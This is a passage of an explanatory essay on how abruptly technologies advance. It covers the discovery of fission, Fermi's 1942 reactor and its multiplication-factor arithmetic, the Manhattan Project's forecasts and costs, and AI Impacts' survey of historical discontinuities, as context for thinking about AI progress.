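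Governments noticed too. On 22 April 1939 the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within a week British officials were trying to buy up Belgian uranium, and a conference in Germany had decided to secure all the uranium in the country. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person that year could have known that nuclear weapons were conceivable.

Yet most of the physicists did not expect to see a bomb soon. They thought that if anyone made one, it would be the next generation. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and nobody knew how to separate more than traces of it. He told colleagues at Princeton that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". It was also doubtful whether anyone could bring the pieces of uranium together fast enough. Szilard, who worried more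 than anyone, thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an airplane.

Part of the evidence for this attitude was collected more than forty years after the events, when the three historians sent questionnaires to 70 scientists who had been active in 1939 and received 37 replies. People who later worked on the bomb might well remember it as having seemed remote. But some of them also acted as if it were remote at the time. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, worked out a formula for the amount of material a chain reaction needs. He hesitated to publish it, but did so in 1939 because he thought nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235. Some of the physicists who had left the task to their successors helped build the first bombs, which exploded in 1945.

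Physicists did not foresee fission. Once they had discovered it, they saw almost immediately where it could lead, but badly overestimated how long that would take.

Public discussion of fission largely stopped in 1940. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had already measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found so few that graphite would work in a reactor. According to Weart, Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he withheld it when the head of his department asked him to.

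German physicists made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. They were experts trying to build the same kind of reactor, but without the correct absorption figure they rejected a material that would have worked.

### The threshold in numbers

Fission releases two or three neutrons, but many of them are wasted. Some escape through the surface of the reactor, and others disappear into the graphite, into impurities, or into uranium that absorbs them without splitting. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes after all these losses. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of:

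*k*ⁿ

A 2% difference in *k* can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. If *k* is 0.99, 37% of the neutrons remain after 100 generations and about 0.004% after 1,000. If *k* is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows 2.7-fold after 100 generations and about 21,000-fold after 1,000.

Below the threshold, a reactor is not completely quiet. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the reactor multiplies them. Suppose that *S* neutrons arrive from this source in each generation. Alongside them are *kS* descendants of the previous generation's arrivals, *k*²*S* of those before, and so on. The total is:

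*S* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S* / (1 − *k*)

A reactor with *k* = 0.9 therefore multiplies its source by 10, one with 0.99 by 100, and one with 0.999 by 1,000. Raising *k* by 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.99, adds 90 to the multiplication, and raising it by another 0.009 adds 900. At *k* = 1 the formula has no finite answer, because the neutron count keeps rising.

Whether this looks sudden depends on what is measured. A yes-or-no test of whether the reaction sustains itself changes only when *k* reaches 1. The neutron count rises slowly at first, then very steeply. Dividing the source by the count gives 1 − *k*, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 and is easy to follow down to zero. The reactor's builders used this third kind of measurement to see the threshold coming, although some writers use the reactor as an image for AI that suddenly takes off.

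### Measuring before building

Fermi's team moved to the University of Chicago early in 1942. They called the reactor a pile because they built it by stacking graphite bricks, many with lumps of uranium inside. Size mattered because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. But no size would be enough if the material was so poor that *k* would be below 1 even in an infinitely large pile.

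The team could find this out from a small stack that was far from working. They put a neutron source near the bottom of a square column and measured how quickly the neutron count fell with height. In better material, more new neutrons replace the lost ones, so the count falls more slowly. An appendix to Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives the theory, which comes down to:

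*k* = 1 + *L*² × (2π²/*a*² − 1/*b*²)

Here *a* is the effective width of the column, *b* is the height over which the count falls to 37%, and *L* measures how far neutrons typically travel. One column was 256.9 centimetres wide, with *b* = 64.52 centimetres and *L*² = 666 square centimetres. These figures give *k* = 1.039 for an infinitely large stack of that material. The same column with another company's graphite gave 1.032. Uranium metal gave a higher value, about 1.07, but the team had only six tons of it, which they put in the middle of the pile.

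The margin for achieving a chain reaction was small. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi's team built thirty experimental piles before the final one. Fermi thought getting enough pure graphite and uranium was probably the greatest difficulty of the development. The finished pile contained about 385 tons of graphite in some 40,000 bricks, and workers drilled 22,000 holes in them for the uranium.

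### Stacking the pile

The team built the pile in October and November, in a squash court under the stands of the university's sports ground. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and the next morning they measured its activity. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. If the material had a *k* of exactly 1 in an endless stack, the result would stay the same as the pile grew. With a higher *k*, it falls to zero at the critical size, where the chain reaction can sustain itself.

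Fermi recorded these readings:

| Layers | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No limit | – |

The activity in the middle column grew elevenfold over the 21 layers from the 15th to the 36th, and nearly tripled over only the last three layers before the 54th. The values in the right-hand column fall steadily, and Fermi's curve through them reached zero at about the 56th layer.

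Extrapolating in a straight line would have given a useful forecast of when the pile would go critical. A line through two neighbouring readings in Fermi's full table predicts the layer at which the right-hand column would reach zero. From the 29th layer onward, these forecasts range from layer 47 to layer 56, and the last one is 56. A photograph in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* suggests that the pile had reached about the 29th layer on 24 November. Lines drawn at that height give layer 51. The team was adding about four layers a day, so a forecast made eight days before the pile went critical would have been wrong by little more than a day.

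*The First Reactor* credits Fermi with predicting the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days in advance. His own report claims accuracy only to the nearest layer, which is still impressive. The longer-range forecast was less accurate. The original plan was for about 75 layers, but according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that *k* was about 0.003 or 0.004 higher than the small columns had indicated. This small error contributed to a large error in the predicted size of the pile because *k* exceeded 1 by only a few hundredths.

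### 2 December 1942

The night shift placed the last layer on 1 December. Strips of cadmium, a metal that strongly absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction from starting. Zinn and Anderson took measurements that evening and were certain the pile would run once they removed the cadmium. They locked the control rods and waited for Fermi and the others.

The next day, the builders held a planned demonstration of a result they already expected. Fermi had George Weil pull the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it must while *k* is below 1, and Fermi announced beforehand where it would settle. Zinn recalled in an interview held by the Nuclear Museum that Fermi's calculations that day were "not really very elaborate". Just before lunch an automatic safety rod dropped because someone had set its trigger too low.

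Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the laboratory, that this time the neutron count would not level off. The count kept climbing, and the official time of the first self-sustaining chain reaction is 3:36 p.m.

With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 generations. This took roughly a minute, so an average generation lasted about a twentieth of a second. A small share of the neutrons come out seconds after the fission that produced them, which slowed the reaction and made the pile easy to control by hand. With one rod a centimetre from the critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to change substantially.

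The pile reached a power of about half a watt before it stopped. *The First Reactor* describes Fermi calling for the emergency rod, but his own report attributes the shutdown to the automatic safety device. Ten days later the team ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, later called the first run the most important scientific event in the development of atomic power. The pile was a prototype with no practical output, but it showed that the method worked. The Army was already negotiating for full-size reactors based on it.

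## The Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1945

American aircraft destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in 1945, six years after physicists began discussing uranium bombs in public. The United States did not commit to building a bomb until 1942, and nearly all the work took place over the next three years.

### Six thousand dollars

The Navy was the first American service to take an interest. In March 1939 Fermi described his experiments to officers and naval scientists. The Navy was less interested in a bomb than in an engine that needed no oxygen, which would let submarines stay underwater indefinitely. According to Badash and colleagues, it offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which agreed to do the research but turned down the money.

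That October an adviser brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter warning of "extremely powerful bombs". Einstein had signed it, and Szilard had helped draft it. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short official history, writes that the committee first spent $6,000, in February 1940, on Fermi and Szilard's work on chain reactions. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts the Army's average spending on the bomb in 1944 at $2.5 million a day, or $6,000 every three and a half minutes.

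The early caution was reasonable. A bomb seemed to need nearly pure uranium-235, and a single 1940 mass spectrometer would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. Fermi was sure his pile would work, but in 1939 he saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

In May 1941 a committee under Arthur Compton reported to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. It thought the United States could have radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and a reactor to power ships in three or four years. It expected a bomb no earlier than 1945, at a date it could not predict. Bush wanted evidence that uranium would matter in a war the country might soon join, but this report and a second one in July contained little.

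### The British calculation

By 1940 Frisch had joined Peierls in Birmingham, where they calculated that a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Earlier guesses had run to tons. Separating the uranium-235 was the main obstacle, so their result made the task hundreds of times smaller.

The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that ten kilograms would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

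Much of the MAUD Committee's report was wrong, though a more accurate one might have persuaded fewer people. The bomb took four years, longer than the committee had predicted. Wellerstein judges that Frisch and Peierls had underestimated the amount of uranium needed, and that German physicists made a better estimate. The committee also recommended only one way of producing the material and dismissed three others that later supplied the wartime bombs.

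The report changed minds in Washington, though not immediately. That summer the physicist Mark Oliphant travelled from Britain to find out why the Americans were doing so little, and won over several of their leading scientists. On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt, who told him to determine whether the country could build a bomb and what it would cost. Roosevelt approved the effort in January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without the MAUD Committee the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb.

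### Paying for every method

Scientists had meanwhile found a second bomb material. Uranium-238, which makes up over 99% of natural uranium, turns into a new element, plutonium, after it absorbs a neutron. Chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium in February 1941 and soon found that it splits more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists could extract it without the difficult sorting of nearly identical atoms. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, the historian Richard Rhodes admired the ingenuity of using uranium-238, which had been a nuisance because it absorbed neutrons, to make something better than uranium-235.

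In May 1942 the scientists in charge compared three methods of separating uranium-235 and a fourth method, the pile, for making plutonium. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended developing all four at once. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of what became known as the Manhattan Project. Two months later the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, one of the separation methods, and decided to go almost directly from laboratory experiments to full-size factories. On 1 December, the day before Fermi's pile first sustained a chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works.

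Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows where the money went up to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | $512 million | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | $478 million | 25% |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | $16 million | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | $183 million | 10% |
| Plutonium works, Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
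| Los Alamos laboratory | $74 million | 4% |
| Materials, research, overhead and heavy water | $237 million | 13% |
| Total | $1,890 million | |

Gosling gives a slightly higher total of $2.2 billion. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Turnover was so high that around half a million worked on it at some point.

About 80% of the project's money went to the sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium, while 4% went to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs. Wellerstein concludes that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

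The factories ran into trouble constantly. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed huge magnets, and copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind them. When the first unit started up late in 1943, its coils short-circuited and Groves shut it down. At the gaseous diffusion plant, uranium gas had to pass through a metal barrier with millions of holes per square inch. Contractors started building the plant before anyone knew how to make a good enough barrier.

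In 1944 Groves added a thermal diffusion plant, using a method that government advisers had passed over since 1940. None of the three plants could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in time on its own, so the engineers ended up running them in sequence, feeding partly enriched uranium from one plant into the next.

At Hanford, in Washington State, the first full-size plutonium reactor started up in September 1944. It ran well for about three hours, then gradually lost power and shut down. The next morning its power rose again, then fell again. The cause was xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and then decays. DuPont's engineers had included many more fuel tubes than the design required, over the objections of scientists who thought the engineers were too cautious. Loading the extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

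### The failure of July 1944

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and its designers first planned to use the same simple method for both uranium and plutonium. A modified gun would fire one piece of the material into another, and together the two pieces would be large enough to explode.

In the summer of 1944, tests on reactor-made plutonium showed that a gun-type bomb would not work with it. The plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons, so the reaction would start early and melt the pieces before they met. The laboratory abandoned the design on 17 July. The project was then spending hundreds of millions of dollars on plutonium and had no workable design for a bomb that used it.

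The only alternative was implosion, which meant squeezing the plutonium from all sides with explosives. A small group had been working on it as a low priority, and its early tests had gone badly. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, creating one division to design the bomb and another to develop the explosives. James Conant, Bush's deputy, sent every scientist he could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every machinist he could find.

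The laboratory exploded an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after it gave up on the plutonium gun. The uranium gun seemed so reliable that the Army used it on Hiroshima without a full test.

### How well the insiders forecast it

The project's leaders left a series of dated predictions, which Gosling's history makes it possible to compare with the outcome:

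| Date | Who | When they expected a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | Date unknown, but not before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | In about two years |
| March 1942 | Bush | Possibly in 1944 |
| November 1942 | DuPont | Plutonium in quantity by 1945 at best, and probably not |
| December 1942 | Bush | Possibly in the first half of 1945 |
| August 1944 | Groves | A uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and perhaps smaller implosion bombs by June |

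The uranium bomb was ready at the end of July 1945, almost exactly when Groves had promised it. Bush's forecast, made in December 1942 before any of the factories existed, was only slightly too early. In 1941, the British had forecast a date two years too early, while Compton's committee had forecast the right date but saw no clear way to build the bomb.

The cost forecasts were much worse. In November 1941 Compton's committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the three separation plants cost about $1 billion. The physicists also underestimated the bomb's explosive power. Late in 1944 they expected the first bomb to equal 1,000 tons of TNT, and by the following spring they expected 5,000, but the Hiroshima bomb equalled about 15,000.

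Few people outside the project could have made any of these forecasts after 1942. The project was so secret that many of its workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima.

### Was Bohr wrong?

In April 1939, Bohr told his Princeton colleagues that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country, and he meant that nobody would build one. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, an interview recorded in 1996, Teller remembered him saying that it would mean turning the whole country into a factory. Wellerstein repeats a story that Bohr later visited Los Alamos and told Teller that the Americans had "done just that".

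The Manhattan Project took up a small share of the American economy. The half a million people who passed through it made up almost 1% of the civilian labour force, and it cost about 0.7% of the $288 billion that the Pentagon later estimated the United States had spent on the war. Wellerstein cites later work on the electricity records that puts Oak Ridge's share of the nation's electricity at about 0.9%, whereas Gosling puts it at a seventh. The project drew more heavily on some resources and, by one estimate Wellerstein reports, took more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943.

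Bohr was right that the physics of a bomb was within reach and that the difficulty lay in producing the material, which took factories on a scale no laboratory could match. He did not know about plutonium, but that route needed giant factories too. His mistake was to assume that the cost would stop anyone from building a bomb. He was speaking in peacetime, and within three years the United States, with its enormous economy, was at war and afraid that Germany would build one first. Somebody who accepted his engineering judgement and then asked which governments could afford the factories might have made a better forecast.

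Whether a bomb could be built also depended on the country. Frisch and Peierls thought that Germany or the United States could build one, but that trying would be a serious gamble for Britain in wartime. Bohr's remark was probably close to literally true for his own country, Denmark.

### Germany

Germany started earlier than the United States. When war broke out in September 1939, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to the uses of fission.

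Early in 1942 German Army Ordnance considered committing to a large programme. It judged a bomb technically possible but too expensive, risky and slow, and expected to win the war soon anyway. Germany continued a small reactor programme, which never produced a working reactor. Wellerstein follows other historians in calling the Army's decision one about resources and risk, and rejects the idea that German physicists simply did not understand the bomb.

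The German officers were almost certainly right that Germany could not build a bomb before the war ended. Even the United States, the richest country in the world, with its factories safe from air raids, did not test one until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The officers were badly wrong about how the war would go, but a crash programme would probably not have saved them.

The Americans did not know that Germany had decided against a bomb. Many of the project's scientists and leaders believed they were in a race and might be losing, and this belief helped justify the spending until Allied investigators learned the truth in 1944.

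### The Soviet Union

Soviet physicists also saw early that an atomic bomb might be possible. In 1939 Igor Tamm reportedly told his students that one could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. The German invasion interrupted Soviet nuclear research, and the later wartime programme was small. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima.

Unlike the Americans before them, the Soviet physicists by then knew that a bomb would work and had a good description of one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British contingent, had been passing them information since 1942. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

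American officials were poor at predicting when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. In mid-1945 an advisory committee, after hearing from the industrialists who had built the project's factories, put the American lead at three to ten years. Groves thought it might be as long as twenty. At the start of July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

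The Soviet programme is weak evidence that the secret was most of the difficulty in building a bomb, though it is sometimes cited as such. The Soviet Union had the design and Stalin's full backing, but it took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, whereas the Americans had taken less than three from the start of the Manhattan Project. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, decided to make its own in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. Wellerstein calls the American programme the fastest on record.

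The Soviet Union was also short of uranium and recovering from a devastating war, so it might have taken even longer without the spies. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated that espionage saved it a year or two. But every country had to build its own reactors or separation plants, and the stolen design didn't help with that.

The American government published an account of the bomb's physics, the Smyth Report, within a week of Hiroshima. As Wellerstein points out, the government could do so because physicists everywhere already knew most of what the report contained. It left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the details of the factories.

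The bomb's success in 1945 removed most of the doubt about whether money spent on developing one would be wasted. That doubt had kept Germany from committing to a full-scale bomb program, and it nearly did the same in the United States.

### How likely was it?

Gosling thinks a series of smaller commitments had made Roosevelt's decision inevitable by December 1942, when he approved $500 million for the factories. Wellerstein calls the wartime bomb "an unexpected and improbable outcome". They are mostly describing different years, since Gosling means the momentum that built up from January 1942 and Wellerstein stresses how easily the programme might never have started. In 1941 Bush and Conant doubted that a bomb was worth the scientists it would tie up, and British advocacy changed their minds. Bush then dealt directly with Roosevelt, who approved a vast programme, apparently without consulting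 anyone else. Wellerstein suspects that a more ordinary process, with more officials entitled to object, would have delayed or stopped it.

The project had produced only three bombs by the summer of 1945, including the one it tested in July. If the xenon problem at Hanford or the failed plutonium gun had delayed it by a few more months, the war might have ended before a bomb was ready.

The physics allowed a bomb within seven years of the discovery of fission, but building one that quickly took a world war, a very rich country and a mistaken belief about Germany. In peacetime the same discovery would probably have led to a bomb considerably later. These conditions matter when the bomb is used as an example of how fast a technology can arrive. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the achievement "near-miraculous" but objects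 to treating it as a general model for applied science, as in the regular calls for a new Manhattan Project against cancer or climate change.

### What the first bombs changed

The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on the 9th. Japan announced its surrender on the 15th. Historians have argued ever since about whether the bombs ended the war, though many people took it as obvious that they had.

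It is hard to isolate the bomb's effect on Japan's surrender because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria within hours. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack shocked Japan's leaders more than the bomb did, because they had been hoping that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Other historians, among them Sadao Asada, think the bomb mattered more, partly because it gave the emperor and the ministers who wanted peace a way to surrender without blaming the army. The emperor's statements can support either side. Of the two events, he mentioned only the "cruel bomb" in his broadcast to the nation and only the Soviet attack in his message to the armed forces two days later.

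A third view is that Japan was already defeated. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion, though later historians have questioned how well its evidence supported this. American submarines and aircraft had cut off Japan's supplies. In March 1945, about 300 bombers carrying ordinary incendiaries had killed nearly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, at least as many as either atomic bomb killed immediately.

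The atomic bomb thus changed weapons technology far more abruptly than it changed how much destruction a country could cause. One airplane could now do the damage that had previously taken hundreds, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear evidence that the first bombs delivered more explosive power per dollar than TNT, though they delivered far more per kilogram. The United States had built only about nine atomic bombs by the summer of 1946. For the first few years of its monopoly, it had too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union with them. Arsenals that could destroy whole countries came in the 1950s.

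### Electricity from the atom

Compton's committee had expected a nuclear ship's engine before a bomb, but the bomb came first. In January 1955, almost ten years after Hiroshima, the American submarine *Nautilus* became the first vessel to sail under nuclear power.

Nuclear electricity took about as long. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs. A small Soviet plant at Obninsk began supplying a public grid in June 1954. Calder Hall in England followed in 1956, with reactors that also made plutonium for British bombs, and the first large American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened at the end of 1957.

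Hopes for atomic power were high by 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He may have been thinking partly of nuclear fusion. Engineers were often more cautious. In the early 1950s C. G. Suits, the head of research at General Electric, warned that atomic power would be expensive and that the public had been misled about it.

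Suits was closer to the truth. Uranium is cheap for the energy it holds, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. Nuclear power also had to compete with cheap coal and oil in the 1950s and 1960s. Nuclear plants supplied roughly 2% of the world's electricity in 1970, nearly three decades after Fermi's pile. Their share peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and fell to about 9% by the mid-2020s, after rising construction costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

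Nuclear power stations had to compete with coal plants that sold the same electricity, whereas no other weapon could do what the bomb did, and its buyer hardly cared about the price. Nuclear power spread much faster where a government wanted it for its own sake. After the 1973 oil crisis, France ordered dozens of reactors of a few standard designs, and by 1990 it had raised the nuclear share of its electricity from less than a tenth to about three quarters.

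## How often technologies jump

Flight and fission are only two cases, and people retell them because they were dramatic. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts assembled the best-known larger collection of cases to help judge whether AI might jump.

### Ten large jumps

The group asked friends, readers and strangers online for technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and offered a bounty for good examples. It also searched the web for graphs with sudden steps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this produced about ninety suggestions. The researchers pursued those for which they could find something to measure and enough old data to show a trend. They left out quantities that would jump for silly reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. By April 2020 they had covered 37 trends by Grace's count, from the height of buildings to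 deaths from syphilis. (The project's own tables list 38.)

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured each jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had passed since the last record. In one example, a record that has been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

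The hard part is deciding what the earlier rate was. The group fitted either a straight line or an exponential curve to the past data, and usually recognised a new, faster trend only after two fast steps in a row. A researcher then called the jump robust if they judged it to be clearly outside the earlier trend.

In all, 63 events produced jumps of at least ten years. Ten of them produced large robust discontinuities:

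| Year | Event | Record | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working Atlantic cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
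| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | First atomic bombs | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Few of these would appear on a list of the most important inventions. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no jump in any of the syphilis figures. American syphilis deaths fell fastest shortly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, showed no jump equal to even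 ten years of progress at the previous rate.

Jumps were much more common in secondary qualities, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in measures closer to what people mainly wanted. The 16 trends in secondary qualities averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Perhaps fewer people were trying to improve the secondary qualities, so one determined builder could beat the record by a wide margin. Grace listed this as a question for later work.

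The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the fitted curve. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the curve fitted to their growth reaches infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship's jump is 11 or 13 years rather than about 400.

Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump, as it did for the airspeed record in 1956. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, but she called it a quick observation that needed checking. The fast progress also does not always last. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century and reached 146.5 metres, a height nobody exceeded for nearly four thousand years.

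### The bomb in years and in dollars

The atomic bomb made the largest jump in the table, and a short calculation comes close to AI Impacts' figure. The measure is how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. Grace writes that explosives improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale over about a thousand years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500.

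Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so the old rate was one doubling every 500 years. The step from 2 to 4,500 took:

log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings

At 500 years per doubling, that is about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts' figure of 7,000 years implies a slightly slower earlier trend of one doubling about every 630 years.

A different curve would give a very different number. On a straight line, explosives had gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, so another 4,498 would have taken about three million years. But the jump is large under any reasonable choice. The lowest figures AI Impacts reports from other assumptions are still over 3,000 years.

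Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so the first practical way of using them was bound to be a large jump on this measure. The group therefore does not think the chain reaction's threshold explains the size of the jump.

Explosive power per dollar shows no such jump, because each kilogram of bomb also cost thousands of times as much. AI Impacts priced a bomb at $25 million, the figure that the pilot of the Nagasaki mission gave an admiral just before take-off. That is $335 million in 2014 dollars, or about $75,000 per kilogram of bomb. TNT had cost about $11 per kilogram in the same dollars. The bomb was therefore some 6,500 times as expensive by weight and 4,500 times as powerful, which made it a slightly worse buy:

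| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with the project's costs shared among nine | $111,000 |
| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | About $400 |

These figures are rough. The 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, so they understate the cost of a TNT bomb. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices to measure a jump against. The first nuclear weapons were not a much cheaper source of explosive power, though later ones seem to have been.

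### A cable and a ceramic

Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. That August, a telegraph cable carried messages under the Atlantic for the first time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* recounts that the cable took more than 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria and failed after six weeks. It was still far faster than a ship for short messages, which explains the jump of 2,085 years. Grace estimated that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

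When the cable failed, people went back to sending all messages by ship for eight years. The 1866 cable lasted. It carried six to eight words a minute, according to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*, so it could have sent the Queen's message in about a quarter of an hour.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable would not have completely surprised anyone following the subject, because telegraphs already worked on land and the cable's promoters had tried and failed twice before they succeeded. Like the airplane in 1919, the telegraph was an existing technology that outperformed ships as soon as it could cross an ocean. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no jump between 1840 and 2015 in a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information sent multiplied by the distance it travels.

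The jump in speed that came with the missile of 1957 was even more predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, and Grace calculated that it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than airplanes could have forecast that speed would jump when rockets gained enough range to make the crossing.

The 1987 jump in superconductors came with much less warning. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest observed temperature for this was about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 and still below 30 in the mid-1980s, and physicists thought theory ruled out going much higher. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and the next year a related ceramic worked at 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting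 temperature* puts the earlier rate at 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 58-kelvin jump equaled about 140 years of progress at that rate. Chu's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS* (2026) describes the 93-kelvin discovery as contrary to every theoretical prediction of the time.

AI Impacts found that progress after the jump averaged 5.7 kelvin a year, making this one of Grace's clearest examples of a jump that began a period of faster progress. At ordinary pressure, however, that period was short. The record reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and then stood for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Researchers in Houston raised it to 151 kelvin in 2026, according to The Daily Perspective's *Houston researchers break 30-year superconductivity record, but the finish line remains distant* (2026). The record therefore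 rose by an average of about 1.5 kelvin a year from 1987, when it was 93 kelvin, to 2026, which is faster than before the jump but far below 5.7.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

AI Impacts looked for jumps, so the share of its trends that contain one cannot show how common jumps are. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere used a less selective list of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia page on the history of technology, including aviation, candles and roller coasters. He judged whether each technology had ever advanced abruptly, relying mostly on its Wikipedia article.

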